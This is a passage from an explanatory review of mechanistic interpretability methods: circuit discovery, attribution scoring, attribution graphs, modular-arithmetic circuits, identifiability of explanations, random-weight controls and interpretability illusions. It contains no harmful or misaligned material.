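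A high growth score doesn't prove that a candidate makes up for the loss. Researchers can test this by removing the main units while holding the candidates at their activations from the intact model. If the damage is much worse than when the candidates can respond, their response was limiting it. Gong and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small, and the correct name's lead fell sharply.

Weakening the core's signal by several different amounts can then show what kind of response this is. Two measurements always fit a straight line, so at least three are necessary, all within the range that real inputs produce. A counterweight's contribution changes steadily as the signal weakens, while a true reserve's would stay near zero at first and then rise.

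Researchers can also remove an entire proposed circuit and search for another that does the same task. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a search for circuits that distinguish living things from objects. In four models, researchers deleted the connections of the circuit they had found, repeated the search on the rest of the network, and found almost nothing that could do the task. This is evidence against a compact backup circuit, but the search could have missed a backup that needed a very large set of connections or worked only on other kinds of sentences.

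## Tracing the path from input to output

A list of important units doesn't show which units activate which others. A model that completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" might have one group of units for Jordan and another for sport. The Jordan group could activate the sport group, which then promotes the answer, or each group could promote the answer separately. In both cases, switching off either group would make "basketball" less likely. To tell the cases apart, an investigator has to switch off one group and measure the other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes this test in an 18-layer model. Suppressing either group had a large effect on the answer but a much smaller one on the other group, so the two mostly work in parallel.

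A circuit adds this kind of information to the list. It consists of units, called nodes, and the connections between them, called edges.

### Finding a circuit

The usual procedure starts with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and have different answers. To study subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues used four templates, with 300 pairs per template to find the circuit and 40 others to test it.

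| Sentence | Verb | Partner sentence | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |

They measured the correct verb's lead, which is its logit minus the other form's, and gave each neuron an attribution score. The simplest score, which Han and colleagues used for their 46 tasks, multiplies the activation difference by the gradient. It fails when a neuron's effect on the lead levels off. For example, a neuron might add 2 to the lead for each unit of activation up to 1, and nothing more above that. If its activation is 3 on the sentence and 0 on the partner, patching in the 0 would lower the lead by 2. But the gradient at 3 is zero,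 so the score is zero.

Integrated gradients, a common method, avoids this by averaging the gradient over the range between the two activations. Here the gradient is 2 for a third of the range and 0 for the rest, so the average is 2/3. Multiplying that by the difference between the activations, 3, gives the correct effect, 2. But calculating the average takes several passes through the model (Arora and colleagues used ten), and the estimate can be noisy in deep networks.

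A newer method called RelP needs only one pass. It treats every curved function in the model as multiplication by a constant, the factor by which the function scaled its input on this prompt. With an input of 2, for example, SiLU outputs 1.76, so RelP treats it as multiplication by 0.88. Gated neurons need a further correction because they multiply two factors together. If the gate's input is 2 and the second factor is 3, the activation is 1.76 × 3, or about 5.3. A calculation that varies one factor at a time credits each with the full 5.3, which doubles the total, so RelP halves the credit given to each.

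These simplifications affect only the scores. After ranking the neurons, Arora and colleagues kept those above a cut-off and tested them in the unmodified model.

### Faithfulness and completeness

The test uses mean ablation. If m stands for the average lead that remains, then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit active − m with nothing active) / (m of the intact model − m with nothing active),

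completeness = (m with everything but the circuit active − m with nothing active) / (m of the intact model − m with nothing active).

"Active" here means that a neuron keeps its own activation instead of the average. Suppose the measurements are as follows.

| Neurons that keep their own activations | Lead |
|---|---|
| All | 5.0 |
| Only the circuit | 4.6 |
| All except the circuit | 1.8 |
| None | 1.0 |

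Faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1.0) / (5.0 − 1.0) = 0.9, and completeness is (1.8 − 1.0) / (5.0 − 1.0) = 0.2. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and, confusingly, 0 for completeness, because the rest of the model should be unable to do the task without the circuit.

Both measures are necessary because neurons can substitute for each other. If either of two neurons is enough to produce an answer, a circuit that contains only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, the worst score, because the rest of the model can still produce the answer. If the answer requires both neurons, a circuit with only one of them has a completeness of 0, the best score, but its faithfulness is also 0.

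Averaging can hide a poor match. If the intact model's lead is always 5, a circuit that produces a lead of 9 on half the sentences and 1 on the other half gets the same faithfulness score as one that produces 5 every time.

### About 200 neurons for verb agreement

Arora and colleagues' circuits scored close to perfect on both measures, averaged over the four templates, with about 200 of the model's nearly half a million neurons.

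Earlier researchers had concluded that circuits made of neurons were much larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to many earlier comparisons using the output of the MLP block, after the down projection has added up the neurons' contributions. One neuron's output vector can have nonzero values in all 4,096 entries of the residual stream, so keeping that neuron's contribution could mean keeping thousands of entries. Using the activations before the down projection made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest that this is because SiLU acts on each neuron separately. Switching from integrated gradients to RelP closed the rest of the gap with autoencoders.

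The figure of 200 depends on what the test leaves in place. Only MLP neurons are nodes in these circuits, so the attention heads still work normally and carry information from the noun to the verb. The other neurons keep their average values, which can supply information the test sentences share, such as the fact that a verb comes next. With the attention heads and these average values in place, about 200 neurons are enough to distinguish singular from plural, but they couldn't produce the verb alone.

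Arora and colleagues also tested the edges. They define the flow along an edge as the share of the target neuron's activation that comes from the source, multiplied by the target's attribution score. If the source supplies 1 of the target's activation of 4, and the target's attribution score is 2.0, the flow is 0.5. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges, an average of 100 per neuron, to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. That is far too many edges to read as a diagram.

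Partner sentences are hard to construct for many behaviours, so the researchers repeated the search for neurons using only the original sentences, scoring each activation against a baseline of zero. Neurons again gave considerably smaller circuits than the other choices when scored with integrated gradients, and scoring with RelP made the neuron circuits even smaller.

### From Dallas to Austin without partner prompts

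Arora and colleagues used this version for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They measured each neuron's contribution to the sum of the five highest logits, kept the neurons that supplied at least 0.5% of that sum, and removed 12 of these by hand. They picked their 23 neurons from the remaining 257.

The sum of the five logits doesn't measure how far "Austin" leads the other candidates. A neuron that adds 1 to each logit gets a high score, although it doesn't affect which of the five comes first. A neuron that adds 2 to "Austin" and subtracts 2 from a rival in the top five gets a score of zero, although it strongly affects the choice between them. Some of the 257 neurons may therefore do nothing specific to Austin, and some neurons that affect which candidate comes first may be missing.

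The six groups of neurons that Arora and colleagues formed match the groups that Anthropic researchers had found in a different model with a different kind of unit. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence because Arora and colleagues chose the neurons by hand and already knew the categories. Some labels also fit their neurons loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group has a description mainly about Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The steering test on the groups used one prompt and one factor per group, chosen between −4 and 4. The test on the single "is" neuron is better evidence because it used the same factors, from 0 to 2, on all 50 questions.

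### Anthropic's attribution graphs

The Anthropic researchers traced the Dallas question with an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contribute to one output on one prompt. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which reads the residual stream and predicts the outputs of the MLP blocks, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the predictions for that layer and all later ones. Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active at each token.

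Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives only a rough copy of the model. For the 18-layer model, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on half of a set of prompts that excluded very easy cases. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add an error node at each layer and token, equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. They also fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the stream at their values from the original run. The result reproduces the original model exactly on that prompt, but it would do so however bad the transcoder was, because a worse transcoder would have larger error nodes.

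With these values fixed, the input to each feature is the sum of its incoming edges. If a "say Austin" feature receives 3 from "Texas", 2 from "say a capital" and 1 from error nodes, its total input is 6, and a sixth of that is unexplained.

The graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that remain in the graph. The best score is 1, whereas lower scores are better on Arora and colleagues' measure of the same name. One graph for an invented acronym scored 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.58 with 27. After pruning, the researchers group the remaining features by hand.

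Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested the Dallas graph by changing features in Claude itself. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Inhibiting the "capital" features did the reverse. When they turned down the "Texas" features and turned on "California" features found with a question about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the state is a real intermediate step. The graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Claude seems to combine the two-step route with a memorised association.

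Effects on the final answer are more informative than effects on other features. To avoid counting a feature's contribution twice, the researchers hold the MLP outputs in a range of layers fixed while they intervene. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the direct effects within that range have to agree with the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also tried several ranges and usually reported the one with the largest effect.

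### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Ablating the neurons that matter for arithmetic couldn't show whether a model carries digits, estimates the total or retrieves a memorized answer. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for "36+59=" partly answers this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which seems to compute the approximate size of the total and its last digit separately.

In one path, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which promotes answers ending in 5. Other paths use rougher information about the two numbers and activate features for totals near 92. If the estimate of 92 is off by no more than 5, the only possible total ending in 5 is 95.

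The researchers tested this by setting features to the negative of their normal activations. Inverting the feature for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but mostly left the estimate alone, and Claude confidently answered 98, ending in the 8 that adding 9 to itself would give. But when they inverted the feature for the final 9, Claude answered 91, whereas adding 6 to itself would have given 92. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but there was no reliable rule for what it would change to.

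Addition is an unusually favourable case because the researchers could measure each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they had earlier labelled features from ordinary text, they had made mistakes, such as taking the feature for 6 and 9 to be one for any sum ending in 5. Labels for features that respond to harmful requests are probably less accurate, since nobody can test those features on every possible request.

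### Where attribution graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some graphs fail because of error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for malware in scrambled spelling, Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This is a problem because unusual inputs like this one are among those that safety researchers most want to understand. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that in related kinds of circuit, removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupts the model.

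Other graphs miss the main step because they don't explain where attention heads attend. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The graph contains edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that an attention head attended to that word because "Aunt" came just before it. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but it didn't show how Claude identified option B, 1945, as the right year.

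The transcoder may also reach the right values through different steps than the model. In a question about Copenhagen, transcoders trained on single layers showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over many layers. The cross-layer version collapsed the Copenhagen features into the first layer. This is easier to read, but it is wrong if the model actually works through the longer chain. In a broader check, changes to the replacement model and to the original had similar effects one layer later, but the differences became much larger over further layers.

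Each graph applies to only one prompt, because the error nodes and attention patterns change from prompt to prompt. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the mechanisms they found operate more widely, but they don't guarantee it.

### Newer tools

Researchers have since worked on some of these problems. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to explain attention patterns by the features that interact to produce them, and adds these explanations to the graphs. In 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, released a public tool that also traces circuits through attention.

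*ADAG* automates the grouping, which can take an expert one to two hours per graph. It groups neurons that depend on the same input words and have similar effects on the output. This is useful because nearby text often isn't enough to explain a neuron's activation. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens gave a good explanation only in the first three layers. ADAG also found groups of neurons that could be steered to affect a jailbreak that elicits harmful medical advice.

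Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, ask a language model to sort the feature descriptions into groups, at a cost of 3 to 61 cents per graph. They tested this on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with an American state as the intermediate step and half with a country. In Gemma 2 2B, the method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of them. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely and amplifying it made the right answer more likely, even on questions the model had got wrong. So the success with the Dallas question extends to other questions of this form. On arithmetic, though, the labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

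They also tried searching without a question in mind. They annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a model pick out the ten most promising, and found two of them interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model being studied completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text hadn't mentioned water.

Researchers have also applied the method to other kinds of model, with similar restrictions. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) covers image generators, but each graph explains one feature at one step of generation, not a whole image.

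### Consistency and specificity

A circuit for a task should contain mostly the same units across examples and matter more for that task than for others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both properties in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, completing a sentence with the right name, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of science questions, one easy and one hard.

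For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of units found in at least half of the prompt circuits. They did this once with whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) as the units and once with single neurons.

They measured consistency as reuse, the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they zeroed out a task's circuit and compared the drop in accuracy on that task with the average drop from zeroing out the other tasks' circuits.

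| Units and attribution method | Median reuse | Specificity gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Components, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits made of components were consistent but hardly specific to any one task. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Each block has 8,192 neurons, so two tasks can depend on different neurons in the same block.

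Circuits made of neurons had the opposite problem. Most of the neurons that score highly on one addition problem do not score highly on addition problems generally. In a model with 229,376 neurons, the circuit for one prompt contains about 22,900, and typically only about 900 of those would also belong to the circuit for the task. That is still far more than chance would produce, since random selections of 10% of the neurons would almost never include the same neuron on half of the prompts.

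Li and Subramani also calculated

necessity = (accuracy without a random set of units − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

For example, if a model's accuracy is 80% when intact, 72% with random units removed and 20% with the circuit removed, the circuit's necessity is (72 − 20) / 80 = 0.65. The measured necessity of circuits made of neurons was about 0.51. Necessity was low for Boolean logic with either kind of unit, even though the component circuits for that task were highly consistent. Removing the neuron circuit for choosing a name didn't affect accuracy on that task at all. Units can therefore recur across many prompts without being necessary for the task.

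These results do not necessarily contradict Arora and colleagues' near-perfect circuits of 200 neurons, because the two projects kept very different shares of the neurons. Arora and colleagues averaged the scores over many near-identical sentences and kept only a tiny fraction. Li and Subramani's main results cover the top 10% on each prompt, which probably include many neurons with little influence, and their science questions vary far more than four sentence templates do. When they kept only the top 1%, still more than 2,000 neurons, reuse remained much lower for neurons than for components. Switching to sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B barely helped.

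The attribution method also affected which circuits were found. For the same task, the component circuits from integrated gradients and RelP had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits from integrated gradients for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Units that appear in two circuits might therefore reflect a tendency of the method rather than something the tasks share.

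### What a tested circuit leaves unexplained

High scores don't establish how the units combine their inputs. For example, a neuron that adds a signal for Texas to a signal for capital cities would have the same two edges in a graph whatever its threshold, so the graph wouldn't show whether the neuron needs both signals to activate or only one.

A graph of a model's circuit also doesn't explain why the model needs the units it has. Ameisen and colleagues can partly explain this for addition. Suppose a feature adds a signal that depends on the first number to one that depends on the second, and is active if the total exceeds a threshold. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, those two totals together exceed twice the threshold. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four signals, so at least one of them must also exceed the threshold, although neither sum is 5. No such feature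 can recognise exactly the sums that make 5, which is why Claude's graph has an intermediate feature for the combination of 6 and 9. (A gated neuron could avoid the problem, because its two factors could each exclude one of the wrong sums.) Unlike a wiring diagram, this kind of argument shows that a simpler circuit of the same parts couldn't work.

Tests on one set of prompts do not establish how a circuit behaves on others. Arora and colleagues tested their agreement circuits on new sentences, but the sentences came from the same templates. The noun that decides the verb is always the second word in three of the four templates and always the fifth in the other. The tests leave the same doubt about the rule as the example of the keys and the cabinet, because each template had its own circuit, and a circuit that went by a word's position would score just as well.

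The same mechanism can also use different features on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because each feature was active in only some of the contexts where "during" comes next. A circuit traced on one of those prompts would omit features that do the same job on the others. An investigator who checked only whether the circuit's features were active on a new prompt could wrongly conclude that Claude had switched to another mechanism.

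## Checking whether the evidence fits only one mechanism

A circuit can score well on faithfulness and completeness without showing which procedure its units carry out. Researchers have come closest to identifying the procedure in very small networks that do one mathematical task, because they can run such a network on every possible input and know some correct procedures in advance.

### Addition on a circle

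Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 from any total of 113 or more. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It first memorized those pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became nearly perfect on the rest too, so by then it must have learned a general procedure. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

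The procedure represents each number a as the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Adding 113 to a number adds k full turns to its angle, so its position on the circle stays the same, as addition modulo 113 requires.

The network's embedding vectors contain the sine and cosine of wa and wb. The attention and MLP blocks then combine them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

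cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

The output weights hold cos(wc) and sin(wc) for every candidate answer c, and the logit of c is

cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c)).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and here that happens only for the right answer. With a single value of k, however, some wrong answer is always 1/113 of a turn away and scores 0.998. The network therefore adds cosines for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which all peak at the right answer and partly cancel everywhere else. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is 16 away from it, would score about 2.6.

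This account is mechanistic because it connects the input to the output through quantities that Nanda and colleagues could look for inside the network, and because it predicts the logit of every answer to every sum. It also explains why the network uses several frequencies.

Some of the tests used the weights. The table that converts neuron activations into logits has 57,856 entries, and ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, reproduce it almost exactly. When the neurons' activations were combined according to those patterns, the predicted cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the results. The formula for the logits explained 95% of their variance. Replacing the network's logits with the formula's cut the loss by about 80%, so the remaining 5% seems to be mostly noise and not a second mechanism.

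Other tests used ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten patterns from the neurons' activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing (4.73).

The account also helped Nanda and colleagues explain the grokking. They measured the five frequencies throughout training and found that the circuit formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the network was still failing on new pairs. Accuracy on those pairs jumped only afterwards, as the network lost its memorized answers.

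### What the neurons' responses would have shown

Suppose the researchers had only recorded activations. One neuron's activation is periodic in both inputs, with k = 42. Most of the others show a similar pattern at one of the five frequencies, so the researchers could have described each neuron accurately and sorted most of them into five groups. Ablating the groups would then have shown that the network needs them. Neither result would have shown how the network combines the two angles.

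There is more than one way to do that. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of network to add modulo 59, a standard transformer and one with constant attention weights. Both placed the numbers on circles, but only the standard transformer followed the procedure above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock.

The other network averaged the two points. On a clock face, the midpoint between 3 and 5 lies on the line from the centre to 4, and so does the midpoint between 2 and 6. Both pairs add up to 8, so the network can find the sum from the line the midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues call this procedure the Pizza because the network has to determine which slice of the circle contains the midpoint.

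The midpoint is closer to the centre when the two numbers are further apart, which weakens the signal:

Clock logit = cos(w(a+b−c)),

Pizza logit = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

On a 12-hour clock, the two procedures would give the answer 8 these logits:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

On a clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the Pizza procedure can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. A real network avoids this problem by using several circles with different spacings. The Pizza network was 32.8% accurate with only one circle left and 91.4% accurate with three.

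Zhong and colleagues could tell the procedures apart because the right answer's logit depends on a − b in one formula but not in the other. They measured this dependence on a scale from 0, where the logit depends only on the difference, to 1, where the difference is irrelevant. The network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the standard transformer scored 0.85.

They also fitted both formulas to the logits of the network with constant attention, keeping one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance, but the Clock formula explained 75%. Someone who had tried only the Clock formula might have taken the 75% as support for it and attributed the rest to noise. A good fit is weak evidence for an explanation until researchers compare it with a rival explanation's fit.

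Networks also learn solutions other than *Clock* and *Pizza*. Some run several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, and others don't use circles at all. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single, more abstract algorithm covers the different solutions. That may well be true, but no one could learn from the abstract description that a particular network performs worse when the two numbers are on opposite sides of its circle. Research on these networks continues with *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which examines how two-layer networks use their circles and how training produces them.

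### Two accounts of the same network

Zhong and colleagues found two procedures in two different networks. In a more troubling case, two teams trained the same kind of network on the same task and disagreed about what it had learned.

The task was to combine shuffles. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and the network has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as two given shuffles in a row. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network assigns each shuffle a matrix, chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two shuffles. If ρ(a) is the matrix for shuffle a, then

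logit of c = trace of ρ(a) × ρ(b) × ρ(c)⁻¹,

where the trace is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, the product is the matrix of a shuffle that leaves every card in place, and that matrix has the largest trace. Addition modulo 113 is a special case, in which the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)).

Chughtai and colleagues supported this with much the same kinds of evidence as the work on addition. The traces for just two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and the embedding and output weights contained the same two sets. They also reported finding the product ρ(a)ρ(b) in the neurons' activations. Ablating the parts that were noise under the theory did not hurt performance.

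In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, apart from very simple ones that record only whether a shuffle is odd or even. In their account, many neurons check where a single card ends up. Suppose the first shuffle moves card 1 to place 3. Card 1 then finishes in place 5 only if the second shuffle moves the card in place 3 to place 5. A neuron can check this by giving each place a number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It adds the number for the place where the first shuffle puts card 1 and subtracts the number for the place whose card the second shuffle moves to place 5. The result is zero if the two places match. Otherwise, either this neuron or a partner with reversed signs is active, which rules out place 5 for card 1. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of a card with a place, are enough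 to identify any shuffle.

Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well. For instance, the number of card positions two shuffles have in common correlates with the traces. They also intervened on 128 networks. Reversing the signs of both inputs to the neurons left accuracy at 100%, but reversing only one reduced it to zero. Replacing the neurons' ReLU with an absolute value lowered the loss. That makes sense if what matters is whether there is a mismatch, not its sign, but there is no reason to expect it under the matrix account.

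Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then concluded, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, that both earlier accounts were incomplete. They found that the network's matrices rearrange a small set of vectors and that each neuron compares two vectors from the set. Such a neuron has the properties that each earlier team had noticed. But Chughtai and colleagues hadn't explained how the ReLU could multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues' description fitted many choices of weights, some of which would work badly.

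The new account also explained why networks learn one set of 4×4 matrices much more often than another set of the same size. The more common set can work with 5 vectors, while the other needs at least 10. Since the network needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, the more common set can work with 25 neurons and the other needs at least 100.

Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not work the way Stander and colleagues described, and the results went in the same direction. An intervention can therefore count strongly against an account if the prediction fails, but a successful prediction is weaker evidence than it looks, because a false account may predict the same outcome.

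### Counting the explanations that pass

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could, in principle, determine its value uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense, meaning that only one explanation of a given behaviour passes a given set of tests.

They studied networks small enough to check every candidate mechanism. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for each of the two input combinations that make the output 1.

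One common strategy is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible sub-network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron as a logic gate that matched its activations. Each circuit had an average of 536 valid labellings, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for its variables in the network. The usual test swaps a variable's value between two inputs, in both the algorithm and the network, and checks whether both outputs change in the same way. The researchers tried two algorithms, and both passed perfectly. Between them, the algorithms could be matched to the network in 159 ways.

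| Neurons per hidden layer | Median explanations, circuit first | Median explanations, algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Some of these explanations differ very little. For example, a circuit and the same circuit with one unnecessary connection count as two, which inflates the counts in the first column. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simpler circuits didn't narrow the explanations to one. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and the network, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

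Training a toy network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Large language models do many things at once, so they might have fewer explanations per neuron than the toy networks, but nobody can count them. It is discouraging that a network larger than the toy networks, which told handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

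### Random networks as controls

The team's later work on "dead salmons", from December 2025, distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit. When a method only predicts, the data may be too weak to rule out the alternatives. Methods that intervene can also leave several explanations, because the network itself may contain several pathways that are each sufficient to produce the output.

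The OR circuit is an example of the second problem, because either unit alone reproduces its output, and so do both together. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates. Méloux and colleagues show that the answer becomes unique if the explanation must also predict the effect of setting one unit's value in the intact network. A circuit with only one unit predicts that switching that unit off will bring the output to 0. The real output stays at 1, and only the circuit with both units predicts this correctly.

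They also propose a test for findings that have nothing to do with what a network has learned. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and then to B copies with random weights, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

If no copy does as well, the p-value is about 0.01 with 100 copies and 0.048 with 20, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

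Méloux and colleagues tested probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a network's activations, by comparing BERT with 100 copies that had random weights. A probe on any layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in the random copies. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn which vectors go with praise. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies.

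The test can also confirm a finding. In Pythia-160M, a probe estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance, and passing them through random layers lowered this to 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. So the trained model builds up information about location, but much of what the probe finds is already in the word vectors.

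Besides using random weights as a control, researchers can randomize a single block, shuffle the labels or use a half-trained copy, and each control tests something different. Méloux and colleagues call the comparison a low bar. Passing it shows that the result depends on something the network learned, but two incompatible explanations of the same network could both pass. They recommend that researchers report all the explanations that fit, not just the one their method returned.

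### A direction that works only when somebody patches it

Activation patching can produce a convincing result in a part of the model that normally plays no role. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole activation. If v is a direction of length 1, and x₁ and x₂ are the activations on two sentences, then patching the second sentence along v gives

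x₂ + (v·x₁ − v·x₂) × v.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first differs between the two sentences, but later layers don't use it. The second could change the model's answer, but it is 0 on both sentences. The direction v = (0.71, 0.71) gives both numbers equal weight.

| Activation | First number (ignored) | Second number (affects the answer) |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 1 | 0 |
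| Second sentence | −1 | 0 |
| Second sentence, patched along v | 0 | 1 |
| Second sentence, both numbers patched | 1 | 0 |

In normal use, the second number never changes. Patching along v sets it to 1 and changes the answer, so v appears to carry the information that distinguishes the sentences. Makelov and colleagues call the second number dormant and the ignored number disconnected.

This can easily happen in MLP blocks. Pythia-1b has 8,192 neurons in each layer but only 2,048 entries in its residual stream, so at least 6,144 independent directions in the neurons' activations have no effect on the stream. A search for directions that change the output can combine one of these with a dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues found such a combination in GPT-2 small, in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing when the model completes a sentence with the right name. They found others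 when studying how a model recalls facts. This could explain why researchers can sometimes edit a fact by changing a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They blamed the examples from real models on how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. They also argued that a direction that predicts and controls a model's behaviour is useful whatever it is called.

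That last point is fair if the goal is to control the model, but a claim that the model itself uses the direction needs more evidence. One simple check is to patch the rest of the activation and see whether it opposes the direction's effect. In the table, v fails this check because the rest of the activation has an equal and opposite effect, so patching both numbers does nothing. The plural direction that Yao and colleagues found in an attention head passes, because swapping the rest of the head's output had only a slight opposing effect. Makelov and colleagues themselves found a direction on the name task in a place where earlier work on the circuit had led them to expect it, and that direction passed further tests.

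### Testing everything a hypothesis says is irrelevant

Causal scrubbing, a method from the non-profit Redwood Research, tests a whole explanation at once. An explanation implies which activations can be swapped for others without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers make all of those swaps and check whether the behaviour stays the same.

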